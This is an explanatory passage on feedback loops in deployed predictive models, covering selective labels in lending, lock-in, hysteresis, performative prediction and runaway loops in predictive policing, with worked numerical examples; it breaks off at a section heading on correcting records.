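# Irreversibility and Hysteresis in the Feedback Loops of Deployed Predictive Models

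## What is a deployment feedback loop, and what makes one hard to reverse?

A predictive model is a computer program that uses what is known about a case to estimate something unknown, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, whether a patient will return to hospital, or which video a viewer will click. Companies and public bodies act on these estimates, and their actions change the world that the estimates describe. A deployment feedback loop occurs when data from that changed world are used for the model's next decisions or to build its next version. Many of these loops are harmless, and some correct errors. Others preserve an early mistake, sometimes even after the operator has switched the model off.

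A lender, for example, first trains a model on records of past loans, which include facts about each borrower and whether they repaid. A learning procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its estimates fit the records. Deployment means starting to use the model on new applicants. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes the simplest decision rule, in which the lender approves an applicant if the estimate clears a fixed threshold and rejects them otherwise. Retraining means fitting the model again on newer data, some of which may exist only because of decisions based on the earlier model.

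Suppose a lender's old records hold 1,000 loans to salaried employees, 80 of whom defaulted, and only 20 loans to self-employed people, 4 of whom defaulted. Suppose also that the true default rate among self-employed applicants is 10 per cent. At that rate, 20 loans would produce 4 or more defaults about 13 per cent of the time, so the high rate in the records is due to chance. The lender approves anyone with an estimated risk below 15 per cent. The first model estimates the risk at 8 per cent for salaried applicants and 20 per cent for self-employed ones, so the lender rejects all self-employed applicants.

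A year later the lender retrains the model with another 1,000 salaried loans and no new self-employed loans, so the salaried estimate gets sharper and the self-employed estimate is still 4 out of 20. After a second year and another retraining, there are 3,000 salaried loans on file and the same 20 self-employed loans. The lender's accuracy checks look excellent throughout because they compare predictions with outcomes only among people who got loans. An estimate that is too pessimistic prevents the loans that would provide evidence against it. If a risky group had looked safe instead, the lender would have lent to that group, seen the defaults and corrected the estimate at the first retraining.

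Researchers call such data selective labels because the outcome, or label, exists only for the cases that a decision selected. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists studies of the problem outside credit, in medical testing, child welfare, hiring, policing and financial auditing. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) use a small example, in which every applicant would repay, to prove how large the error can be. Nine in ten applicants have a feature x equal to −1 and one in ten has x equal to 1. The model's score is θx, where θ is a single parameter between 0 and some limit B, and the lender approves any score of zero or more. If the lender had everyone's outcome, the best fit would be θ = 0, which approves everyone. But if θ starts anywhere above 0, only the applicants with x = 1 get loans. They all repay, so a larger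 θ fits their records better, and retraining pushes θ to B, as far from the right answer as the range allows. The lender now refuses nine-tenths of applicants, all of whom would have repaid, although the model has not changed anyone's behaviour. The example is contrived, because a model of this form cannot give everyone a high score, and it does not show how large the error usually is.

Lenders have long known about the gap and try to fill it with "reject inference", which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) describes as imputing the missing outcomes of rejected applicants by reweighting or extrapolation. Any such method relies on an assumption about people whose outcomes the lender never observed. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that the standard corrections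 for skewed samples often fail here, even when the records contain every relevant fact about each applicant. For example, reweighting can compensate for a kind of borrower that is rare in the data, but a strict cut-off leaves some kinds with no cases to reweight.

### Types of loop

The lender's loop runs through its training data, but decisions can also feed back by other routes. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues sort loops into five types by the part of the process that the decision alters (*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, 2023). These types covered every example they found in 24 papers.

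| Loop | What the decision alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes forward to be assessed | People whose accent a voice assistant mishears stop using it |
| Individual | The person's real characteristics | Recommended news shifts a reader's opinions |
| Feature | The measurements of the person | Repaying an approved loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| Model | Which cases enter the training data | An employer learns about the skills only of those it hired |
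| Outcome | The result that the model predicts | A high-risk rating brings a higher interest rate, which makes default likelier |

One lending system can contain all five types of loop at once. A loop's type alone does not determine whether it entrenches anything, as Pagan and colleagues found when they simulated a recommender with 1,000 users in two groups, one more interested than the other in the promoted item. In the version with a sampling loop, users who got no recommendation left, and the chance that a replacement came from either group equalled that group's current share of users. The less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89 over 10,000 steps and stayed there. In the version with a feature loop, the recommender initially underestimated one group's interest, and new clicks corrected the estimate until the bias was gone.

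Their model version is the closest to the lender. Predictions for the less keen group stayed poor for a long time but eventually became accurate, because noise in the measurements occasionally pushed a member of that group over the threshold, which let the platform observe a response. The noise had the same effect as exploration, which means deliberately trying options that the model does not currently rate best. The simulations use invented settings, so they can't show how often each result occurs in practice, but they do show the difference between a loop that corrects itself slowly and one that never does.

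A feedback loop can help make a model's prediction come true or help prevent the predicted outcome. In *When Predictions Shape Reality*, Fybish and Susnjak (2025) contrast two hospital models. One forecasts that a patient will probably die, which can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, after which the patient dies. The other forecasts that a patient will soon be readmitted, which can prompt follow-up care that prevents the readmission. Both are examples of performative prediction, meaning prediction that influences the outcome it predicts.

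### Five ways for an effect to last

People who call a loop "hard to reverse" may mean any of five things, and a lawn between a railway station and an office block can illustrate them all. The first is persistence, which means that an effect outlasts its cause but eventually fades. If commuters cut across the lawn during a week of roadworks, they flatten the grass. When the roadworks end, they return to the pavement, and the grass recovers on its own within a month.

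Suppose instead that people keep crossing. The first few swerve around a parked van, later walkers prefer ground that others have already trodden, and after a year a bare track follows the swerve. If the van had been parked somewhere else, the track would have formed in a different place. This is path dependence, in which the long-run outcome depends on early events, including chance ones. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, defines it by contrast with processes that eventually settle into the same long-run pattern wherever they began.

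Suppose the grass dies once 100 people a day use the track. If traffic then drops to 90, the track stays bare because feet have packed the soil too hard for seed to take root. The grass returns only when traffic falls below 20 a day. This is hysteresis, in which reversing a change requires pushing the control, here the traffic, well past the point at which the change happened. Between 20 and 100 walkers a day, the track can stay either grassy or bare, and an observer can't tell which from the current traffic alone. The word comes from the study of magnets. An iron bar magnetised by a strong magnetic field stays magnetised when the field returns to zero, and removing the magnetism takes heat or a field in the opposite direction.

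Next, the office opens a new entrance, and a straighter path across the lawn would save everyone a minute. Commuters still take the old track because it is firm and the grass is wet, and nobody gains by being the first to tread a new one. The track is locked in, meaning that it persists under normal use even though a better one is possible. Finally, heavy rain cuts the track into a gully and washes away the topsoil. Keeping everyone off the lawn no longer brings it back, and trucking in soil would cost far more than the fence that could have prevented the damage. The change is now irreversible in practice, meaning that no available action restores the earlier state, or that doing so takes far more resources than the original change did.

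A real case can have some of the five without the others. The lender's estimate for the self-employed is path dependent, because it depends on 20 early loans, and locked in, because those applicants would meet the lender's own standard if it knew their true risk. Yet it is cheap to reverse. If the lender made 30 trial loans and the expected three defaulted, the estimate would become 7 out of 50, or 14 per cent, and normal lending would resume. Persistence and hysteresis are harder to tell apart, because a lawn that will recover and one that will not can look the same a week after the last commuter has gone. Similarly, when a model's effects remain after it is withdrawn, it is hard to tell whether they will fade without some idea of how long an ordinary recovery takes.

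### Lock-in and its critics

Lock-in entered economics through the study of competing technologies. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, considered two technologies, A and B, and buyers who arrive in random order. Half of the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology also becomes more useful as more people adopt it. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of adopters so far, a buyer who prefers B gets b + s·n_B from choosing B and a + s·n_A from choosing A, where b is larger than a and s is the benefit of each extra adopter. That buyer chooses A once A's lead, n_A − n_B, exceeds (b − a)/s. From then on everyone buys A and its lead keeps growing. B has a similar threshold, and the random order of early arrivals determines which threshold the market reaches first. A small subsidy to B could change the outcome early on, but later it has no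 effect because the gap it would have to close widens with each sale. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, added that buyers' rational expectations about later adopters can strengthen the tendency toward lock-in.

The most famous example is the QWERTY keyboard. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) argues that typists in the 1890s had memorised one layout and were expensive to retrain, while manufacturers could rearrange a machine's keys cheaply. So manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists, and a layout that David considered inferior became the standard.

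Liebowitz and Margolis dispute both the keyboard history and the lesson drawn from it. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* separates three degrees of path dependence. In the first, the lasting choice does no harm, as when someone parts their hair on the left by whim and does so for life. In the second, a buyer commits to a technology that later proves worse, but the choice was not a mistake at the time because nobody could have known. In the third, people fail to take a better option that was both known and feasible. Liebowitz and Margolis count only the third as a real inefficiency, and they expect it to be rare because anyone who notices the waste has a reason to end it. David replied that this standard is oddly strict. If an outcome counts as bad only when the gains from escaping it exceed the costs, then the costs of escape are not counted as a loss, even though foresight might have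 avoided them. He also uses "lock-in" more neutrally, for any state, good or bad, that a system cannot leave without an outside push.

The objection is fair: anyone who calls a deployed model entrenched must show that a better state was within reach, not just that the model has lasted. But its optimism depends on someone noticing the waste, which is hard with selective labels. The lender with 20 old loans has no record of which rejected applicants would have repaid. A rival might discover these borrowers if it did not train on similar files. Whether the lender's error is blameless ignorance or a remediable failure then depends on whether it could have afforded the thirty trial loans.

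### Where the effects remain

Deleting a model removes its parameter file, but the model's use has also left effects in four other places, which deletion alone does not undo.

The training data are the most obvious way a model's effects can outlast it. If the lender replaces its model, the new one starts from the same records with the same gaps, and so does a loan officer who reads the files by hand. The records may also contain outcomes that the old model helped cause, such as defaults under punitive interest rates, which look like any other defaults.

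People's circumstances are a second store of a model's past effects. An applicant who was refused may have borrowed at a worse rate or given up on a business, and a new scoring rule does not reverse those losses. Operators could review old decisions, but they seldom do. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of systems that their owners abandoned or came under pressure to abandon, found that most owners who withdrew a system after deployment did not reconsider its past decisions. It found no evidence that employers re-screened rejected résumés or that agencies reopened closed child-welfare cases. Among the exceptions, a settlement in Idaho guaranteed that people whose home-care budgets an algorithm had cut would continue to receive the original amounts. In Arkansas, three plaintiffs shared $460,000, while hundreds of others with similar cuts got nothing.

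Habits and connections outlast a model too. Self-employed people who have heard that the lender refuses them stop applying, and they have no particular reason to check whether it has changed its system. The speaker who gave up on the voice assistant has no particular reason to try it again either, and a reader may keep subscriptions that grew out of old recommendations after the recommender is replaced.

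The last store is institutional. An organisation that adopts a model reassigns staff, rewrites forms and builds other procedures on the model's output. *The Fall of an Algorithm* reports that officials scrambled to train human assessors when courts struck down algorithms that assessed people's eligibility for care. When Britain's 2020 A-level exams were cancelled because of Covid-19, the authorities used an algorithm to standardise teachers' assessments. After protests, the exam boards tried to undo the algorithm's decisions by withdrawing the results worldwide and issuing grades based on the teachers' assessments alone. Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *The Algorithmic Imprint*, interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers in Bangladesh, where many schools enter pupils for these exams, and found that the procedures built to feed the algorithm still shaped what came after it. One participant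 said of the calculation that "its ghost [spirit] lived on in the revised output". Such interviews can identify what remained, but not how large the effect was or how long it would take to fade.

An effect removed from one store can also return from another. If self-employed people have stopped applying to a lender, it will still collect almost no data on them after it deletes its model and discards the tainted records. Its next model will then have as little information about them as the last one did.

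## When can a feedback loop settle in more than one place?

Whether a correction undoes a loop's effects depends largely on how many resting states the loop has. A resting state is a combination of model and surroundings that further retraining leaves unchanged. If a loop has only one and converges to it from every starting point, an early error can delay settling but can't change where the loop settles. If it has two or more, the outcome depends on the loop's history, so a bad batch of data or a short-lived policy can have permanent effects. Researchers studying performative prediction have worked out conditions for both cases.

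### Loops with one resting state

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) provides the standard framework. In it, θ denotes a model's parameters, and D(θ) denotes the distribution of people and outcomes that results from deploying that model. The distribution map is the rule linking each θ to its D(θ). A bank's map would give, for each scoring formula the bank might adopt, who would apply, what they would report about their finances and how many would default. When the bank retrains, it picks the parameters with the lowest average loss (a numerical measure of prediction error) on data that the current model helped to produce. A stable point is a model that retraining leaves unchanged.

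A performatively optimal point is the model with the lowest loss when each candidate is evaluated on the data it would itself produce. Retraining may not find it, because retraining compares all the candidates on the same data, which came from the previous model. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the coin lands heads with probability 0.7 plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds one half. Retraining settles on a forecast of 75 per cent, and the coin then lands heads 75 per cent of the time. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is about 83 per cent. The coin then lands heads only 77 per cent of the time, but the exaggerated forecast has a smaller error because it makes the coin more predictable. "Optimal" here refers only to prediction error, not to whether the outcome is good for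 anyone.

The main theorem of Perdomo and colleagues relies on three numbers. The first is the sensitivity, ε. Changing the model's parameters by one unit shifts the data distribution by at most ε, measured by the earth mover's distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another. The other two numbers describe the loss. β caps how quickly its slope changes as the parameters or the data change. γ is its minimum curvature, and the larger it is, the less the loss's lowest point moves when the data shift. Perdomo and colleagues proved that each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is less than γ/β, that factor is below one, so the differences between starting models die out and every start leads to the same stable point.

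Suppose a platform predicts how many minutes viewers will spend on a video and promotes the video accordingly, so that the average viewing time is 10 + 0.5 × prediction. If the first prediction is 0, viewers average 10 minutes, and the retrained model predicts 10. Viewers then average 15 minutes, then 17.5, and the predictions approach 20. If the first prediction is 100, the next ones are 60, 40 and 30, and they also approach 20. For squared error, β and γ are both 2, so the theorem requires ε to be below 1. Here ε is 0.5, and the distance from 20 halves each round.

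This loop cannot show hysteresis, because each level of advertising has exactly one resting prediction. Suppose an advertising campaign raises the 10 to 14 and lasts long enough for the predictions to climb to their new resting value, 28. When the campaign ends, retraining lowers the predictions to 24, 22, 21 and so on, back to 20. Hysteresis needs at least two resting states at the same setting of the control, since otherwise the setting alone would determine where the system rests.

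A loop with only one resting state can still settle on a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example with ε between γ/(2β) and γ/β. Retraining converges, as the theorem guarantees, but to the model with the highest loss on the data that results from its own deployment. The loop is locked in, but it has no hysteresis because it has no other resting state.

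### What stronger feedback can do

When ε exceeds γ/β, the theorem no longer applies, and the loop may never settle. If viewing time were 10 + 1.5 × prediction, predictions starting at 0 would go to 10, 25 and 47.5 and keep growing without limit. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, an event happens exactly when its forecast probability is below one half. Retraining then alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, proved that when several decision makers predict the same outcome and update their models too aggressively, the predictions can become chaotic. Strong feedback is therefore not enough to produce lock-in.

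For a loop to have two stable states, the outcome must respond steeply to the forecast somewhere between the extremes, though the response can be flat at the extremes themselves. *Approximate Regions of Attraction in Learning with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (Dong, Zhang and Ratliff, 2021) studies an event whose probability is an S-shaped function of the forecast, equal to 0 when the forecast is 0 and to 1 when the forecast is 1. With squared error, full retraining sets each new forecast to the probability that the previous forecast produced. On the paper's curve, a first forecast of 0.20 leads to forecasts of about 0.17, 0.11 and 0.02, and eventually to 0. A first forecast of 0.25 leads to 0.28, 0.33 and 0.45, and eventually to 1. The dividing line is near 0.23. The forecasts are perfect at both ends, so an operator who checked the model's accuracy at one end would find no sign that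 the other exists.

Even so, this operator could escape by reinstating an old model. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that the environment in the basic framework has no memory and reacts to each model as if it were the first. An operator stuck at 0 could therefore deploy a forecast of 0.25 and start the climb to 1. Rolling back to an earlier model always restores the earlier data in this framework, but only because the framework assumes an environment without memory.

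### Adding memory

*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2022) drops that assumption and replaces the distribution map with a transition map, in which the next distribution of data depends on both the current distribution and the model. In one example, the next distribution is a weighted average of the current distribution, with weight 1 − δ, and the distribution that the current model would eventually produce, with weight δ. If δ is 0.1, the gap between the two shrinks by a tenth each period.

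Suppose an operator withdraws a model after long use. After n periods, 0.9ⁿ of its effect remains. That is 73 per cent after three periods, half after about 6.6 (ln 0.5 / ln 0.9), and about a tenth after 22. The effect persists without being locked in, although an evaluator who looked after three periods could easily mistake it for permanent.

Retraining during the recovery can slow it down. If viewing time in the earlier example also closes only a tenth of its gap each period, and the platform keeps retraining, the average changes from m to 0.9m + 0.1(10 + 0.5m), which is 0.95m + 1. It still tends to 20, but only a twentieth of the gap closes each period, and half the effect remains after 13.5 periods instead of 6.6. Recovery is slower because the old behaviour enters the new training data, and the resulting predictions partly sustain it.

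Brown and colleagues define a joint sensitivity, ε, that limits how strongly the next distribution responds to changes in the current distribution or the model. If ε is below 1, each fixed model has exactly one resting distribution, which the population reaches from any start. If the operator also retrains, convergence to a single resting pair of model and distribution requires the stricter condition ε(1 + β/γ) < 1. For squared error, this lowers the limit on ε from 1 to one half. They illustrate this with an outcome equal to 1 + ε × (previous outcome) + ε × (prediction). The retrained prediction equals the previous outcome, so the difference between successive outcomes is multiplied by 2ε each round. At ε = 0.6 the differences grow, and the predictions never settle.

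A loop that fails such a condition may still have only one resting state. The slow viewing example has a joint sensitivity of 0.9, well above one half, yet it always returns to 20. The condition is too strict there because it applies the same ε to both influences, even though the prediction has a much weaker effect than the previous outcome.

A temporary effect can also matter. Brown and colleagues simulated a lender whose applicants belonged to three groups that learned of each new scoring model at different speeds. In one setting, the fastest group received 2.37 per cent more predictions of "will not default" than the slowest over the first ten rounds. The gap eventually closed, but an applicant refused in an early round would not necessarily have got the loan later.

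### A loop with two resting states

A small invented model can show true hysteresis. Suppose a recommender divides viewers' attention between one favoured kind of video and everything else, and let q be the favoured kind's share of exposure in the current period. More exposure brings more clicks, which bring more exposure in the next period:

next q = S(8(q − k)), where S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

S is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The number k is a corrective penalty that the operator can raise to push the favoured kind down.

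At k = 0.5, a share of exactly one half stays the same, but any departure from it grows. A share of 0.51 becomes 0.52, then 0.54, 0.58 and 0.65, and settles near 0.98. A share of 0.49 falls in the same way and settles near 0.02.

Now suppose the operator starts with a low penalty, raises it slowly, and later lowers it again, waiting at each value for the share to settle.

| Penalty k | Resting share on the way up | Resting share on the way down |
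|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| 0.4 | 0.991 | 0.063 |
| 0.5 | 0.979 | 0.021 |
| 0.6 | 0.937 | 0.009 |
| 0.7 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

As the penalty rises, it seems to have almost no effect. The high state disappears when k passes about 0.633, and even then the share falls slowly at first. If the operator moves k from 0.63 to 0.64, the share slips from 0.88 to 0.80 over ten periods and then drops below 0.01 in the next eight. Lowering k back to 0.6, or further to 0.5 or 0.4, does not then restore the share. The low state disappears only when k falls below about 0.367, and the share then climbs back to 0.99.

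With the same numbers, the effect of the penalty k depends on when the operator applies it. If the operator sets k at 0.5 while the favoured kind still has less than half of the exposure, its share falls to 0.02. If the operator waits until the share has settled at 0.98, the same penalty leaves it there, and only a penalty above 0.633 would dislodge it.

Whether two states are possible depends on the number 8, the strength of the feedback. Call it b. The curve is steepest in the middle, where one extra percentage point of exposure now produces b/4 extra points in the next period. If b is 4 or less, an extra point never produces more than one, so every penalty has a single resting state. If b is greater than 4, some range of penalties has two stable states. The edges of that range are the penalties at which the curve just touches the line where next q equals q:

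q± = ½(1 ± √(1 − 4/b)) and k± = q± − (1/b) ln(q±/(1 − q±)).

Litchiowong (2026) proved this result in *Phase Transitions in Affective Meaning Divergence* for a model that uses the same curve to describe how partners in a conversation stop repairing misunderstandings. The range is 0.06 wide at b = 5, 0.27 at b = 8 and 0.36 at b = 10. A b below 4 also meets the condition of Perdomo and colleagues. For squared error, their theorem requires ε to be below 1, and ε is the steepest slope of the response, b/4.

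Litchiowong also shows that recovery slows near the edge of the range. In the low state, about 17 per cent of a small disturbance remains after one period at k = 0.5, compared with 82 per cent at k = 0.37. Slow recovery can therefore mean either that the loop has ordinary memory or that it is close to a jump.

### Two states in a loop with real images

The exposure model has two states because of the curve chosen for it. In *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, Saig and Rosenfeld (2025) find two states in an ordinary learning problem, where groups of users grow when a model serves them accurately and shrink when it does not. They prove that if the operator always retrains to get the most accurate classifier available, every stable state contains only one group. Mixed states can exist, but any small imbalance ends them. Which group survives can depend on the starting mix.

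A less ideal case used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with the original images as one group of users and their mirror images as the other. The neural network was 92.6 per cent accurate when only one group remained and 93.5 per cent when the two were equally common, because each group supplied useful examples for the other. Yet only the one-group states were stable in the simulated dynamics, so the loop would get stuck in a state where accuracy is lower even for the users who remain. The images and accuracies are real, but the experiment could not test its assumption that users leave in proportion to errors.

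The number of resting states also depends on ordinary engineering choices. The mixed state was stable in a second experiment, which used handwritten digits and some deliberately wrong labels. Saig and Rosenfeld also show that an operator can stabilise a mixed state by giving the shrinking group's examples more weight. If the target is an equal split and one group has grown to 70 per cent, the operator trains the model as though that group made up 30 per cent.

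Models with several possible long-run outcomes also appear in research on police patrols, workers' investment in qualifications, and pricing programs. The research on patrols uses urns of coloured balls, and the pricing programs learn by trial and error using Q-learning.

### Feedback that passes through several models

A loop can also run through models that belong to different organisations. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *The Reflexivity Threshold*, record in a matrix how strongly each organisation's deployment can shift every other organisation's best model. The spectral radius of this matrix is the factor by which a disturbance eventually grows or shrinks per round. If it is below 1, simultaneous retraining leads to the same stable combination of models from any starting point, even in a large network. For example, if nine firms stand in a ring and each shifts the next firm's model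 by half of its own change, the spectral radius is 0.5, so the models converge. An older test guarantees convergence only if the square root of the sum of the squared effects is below 1. In this example it gives 1.5, so it cannot establish that the models converge.

The network can also be less stable than its parts. In a two-person version of the S-curve, Litchiowong shows that stability can fail only if the product of the two feedback strengths exceeds 16. Strengths of 3 and 6 meet that requirement, although 3 is below the single-loop threshold of 4. An audit of only the weaker participant would miss the problem. Mahrous and Di Pietro construct cases with a spectral radius above 1 in which any learners that see only local information keep accumulating losses over a long period. They show that a single resting state is no longer guaranteed in such networks, but not that several exist.

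### The case that retraining corrects itself

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) argues that loops need not amplify early errors, even if the model influences the outcome far more than anything else does. Hardt assumes that the average outcome for an item is α × f* + β × prediction, where f* is a stable signal that the model cannot affect, such as the quality of a video. In Hardt's illustration, a click is 90 per cent the result of the platform's ranking and 10 per cent the result of quality, so β is 0.9 and α is 0.1.

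Suppose a good video deserves a score of 8 and a poor one a score of 4, but the first model scores them 2 and 10 respectively. Each retraining keeps nine-tenths of the old prediction and adds a tenth of the true quality, so the error shrinks by 10 per cent a round and halves in about 6.6 rounds. The good video overtakes the poor one after eleven rounds, and the scores converge to 8 and 4. The first model's mistake fades slowly, but it does not affect where the scores settle.

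If β is 1 or more, plain retraining does not converge. Hardt's remedy is regularisation, a penalty of size δ on large predictions, which divides each new prediction by 1 + δ. Retraining then converges whenever the absolute value of β is less than 1 + δ. With α = 0.1, β = 1.5 and δ = 3, the two scores settle at 0.32 and 0.16, which are far too low but in the right order. Rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round also recovers the right order, however strong the positive feedback, unless the first model is exactly opposite to the stable signal. The right order may be enough for a platform that only ranks videos, but a lender that compares a default probability with a fixed threshold also needs the probability to be accurate.

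A feedback loop cannot have a second resting state if the outcome responds to the prediction along a straight line, because that line crosses the line of self-confirming predictions only once, unless the two coincide. An S-curve can cross it three times. Hardt extends the result to some S-shaped responses, but these become straight lines when the model's score and the loss function use a suitable scale, such as log-odds. The exposure loop does not fit this pattern, because the next share depends on the current share itself, which cannot go below 0 or above 1.

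Hardt also assumes that samples are unlimited and that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data, however rarely. The lender that rejected every self-employed applicant violates the second assumption, because its records never include the stable signal, which is those applicants' true ability to repay.

The same algebra applies to language models trained partly on text from earlier models. If a fixed share of each new training set is fresh text from a reliable source, the first model's influence shrinks by a constant factor each round. If developers keep all the old data and add equal amounts of fresh and generated text, the influence falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. With no fresh text at all, the model stays where it began, so every starting point is a resting state.

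### Guarantees that allow any history

Many organisations act on cut-offs, so a small change in a model can cause a jump in outcomes. The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues does not cover such jumps. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) give the example of schools that provide extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cut-off. In data from Wisconsin, the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cut-off. Farina and Perdomo therefore make no assumption about how people respond.

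Farina and Perdomo study no-regret algorithms, which are learning methods whose average loss over many rounds is no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight for the same data. Fitting each new model to all past data, instead of just the latest batch, has this property when the loss is curved strongly enough. Farina and Perdomo prove that if an operator chooses at random among the models such an algorithm has produced, the mixture is stable, meaning that no single model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the data the mixture generated. In the example where forecasts alternated between 0 and 1, fitting to all past data brings the forecasts towards one half.

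A modified form of the result also holds when data depend on the entire history of deployed models. It applies to the sequence of models as a whole and compares that sequence with alternatives only on the data the sequence produced, so it allows any number of resting states. In the exposure loop at k = 0.5, a model that always predicts a share of 0.02 makes almost no error and passes the test. So does a model that always predicts 0.98 in the other state. Farina and Perdomo present their work as an explanation of why common algorithms do not produce runaway loops, in which operators keep changing a model because it never fits its own data. Entrenchment is a different danger, because a locked-in model can fit its own data perfectly. Brown and colleagues had already warned that regret is hard to interpret when the environment adapts to the learner.

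### Telling one state from two

All of these conditions are hard to check on a working system. Brown and colleagues say there is no clear way to verify that a fixed transition map exists, let alone measure its sensitivity. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no real-world data set that records a distribution map. To collect one, an organisation would have to deploy many different models and record how people responded to each, which could be very expensive or even unethical.

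A more limited test would be to approach the same setting from both directions. In the exposure loop, an operator would find a share of 0.98 after raising the penalty to 0.5, but 0.02 after lowering it to 0.5. In the viewing loop, both approaches would end at 20 minutes. The operator would have to wait for the temporary effects of the earlier setting to fade, since even a loop with one resting state can give two different readings at first. If the difference between the readings shrinks by a tenth each period, about a tenth of it would remain after 22 periods.

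## Does predictive policing keep sending patrols to the same places?

Place-based predictive policing uses records of past crimes to forecast where the next ones will happen, so that police can patrol there. PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, divided a city into 500-foot squares and marked the riskiest for each shift. The worry is that officers find crimes where the software sends them, those crimes enter the records, and the software sends officers back to the same squares. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this loop mathematically. In the model, the loop's long-run behaviour depends mostly on how much of the data comes from officers' own patrols.

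### The urn model

Suppose one officer covers two areas, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for every recorded crime in A and a black ball for every one in B. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the area that matches its colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The share of red balls is therefore both the department's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the next patrol. Ensign and colleagues call the crimes that officers find on patrol discovered incidents, and for now every ball in the urn represents one of these.

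Suppose also that a patrol has the same chance of finding a crime in either area. If 60 per cent of the balls are red, 60 per cent of patrols go to A and, on average, 60 per cent of the new balls are red, so the share has no tendency to return to one half. Chance still moves it, but each new ball changes it less as the urn fills, and it eventually settles. The final share is a random draw from a beta distribution whose two parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0 to 100 per cent is equally likely. If it starts with 100 of each, the share ends between 46.5 and 53.5 per cent about two-thirds of the time. If it starts with 90 red and 10 black, the share usually ends close to 90 per cent, even though crime is equally common in both areas. This is path dependence, because the early records and the luck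 of the first patrols permanently fix the outcome.

Now let a patrol find a crime 10 per cent of the time in A and 11 per cent of the time in B. If x is the share of red balls, the chance that the next ball added is red is

0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x)).

At x = 50 per cent this is 47.6 per cent, and at x = 90 per cent it is 89.1 per cent. It is always a little below x, so A's share of patrols keeps falling, and in the long run every patrol goes to B. This happens from any starting mix, so the loop locks in without path dependence. Whether the result is bad depends on the goal. Ensign and colleagues want each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime, which would give A 47.6 per cent. A chief who cared only about crimes found per patrol would send every patrol to B.

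However, this drift can be very slow. On average, the number of red balls in the urn grows as the number of black balls raised to the power 10/11. Starting from 100 balls of each colour, A's share falls to 40 per cent after about 14,000 new incidents, but it reaches 10 per cent only after about 3.5 trillion, more than any city will ever record. A small difference in crime rates is therefore a serious danger only if something speeds up the drift, as discarding old records does. If each period's patrols depend only on the previous period's finds, the ratio of A's patrols to B's is multiplied by 10/11 every period. A's share then falls from one half to 10 per cent in 23 periods, or about eleven years if each period is 180 days.

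### Adding crimes that residents report

Most police records also include crimes that residents report, and those arrive wherever the officer happens to be. Let d_A and d_B be the rates at which patrols discover crimes, r_A and r_B the rates at which residents report them, and w_d and w_r the weights of the two kinds of record, which add up to 1. The share settles where new records arrive in the same proportion as the existing ones:

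x = (w_d·d_A·x + w_r·r_A) / (w_d·d_A·x + w_d·d_B·(1 − x) + w_r·(r_A + r_B)).

Ensign and colleagues solve this for the long-run share:

x* = (1 + κ)/2 − √(((1 + κ)/2)² − λ*κ),

where λ* is A's share of reported crime, r_A/(r_A + r_B), and κ is w_r(r_A + r_B) divided by w_d(d_B − d_A). A large κ means that residents' reports outweigh the difference in what patrols find. If both kinds of record reflect the true rates of 10 and 11 per cent, the results are as follows.

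| Weight of reported crimes | κ | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 47.6% (the true share) |
| 0.5 | 21 | 46.4% |
| 0.1 | 2.33 | 37.6% |
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 9.0% |
| 0 | 0 | 0% |

Reported crimes therefore weaken the feedback loop considerably, but they never remove the error while discovered crimes also count. The error is larger when the areas' crime rates are further apart. If the rates are 10 per cent in A and 30 per cent in the other area, and reported and discovered crimes have equal weight, A has 25 per cent of the crime but its share of patrols settles at 17.7 per cent.

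Reported crimes also remove the dependence on history. As long as their weight is above zero and residents of both areas report some crimes, the equation has exactly one solution between 0 and 1. A department that starts with 900 records in A and 100 in B therefore ends up with the same share as one that starts with 100 in A and 900 in B. The loop is biased, but the share would return to 47.6 per cent if the department stopped counting discovered crimes.

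In practice, the weight of reports depends on the crime. Victims report most of the car thefts that police know about, whereas a drug deal usually enters the records because an officer saw it. A police force could therefore have a fairly harmless feedback loop for one offence and a runaway loop for another.

### Correcting the records

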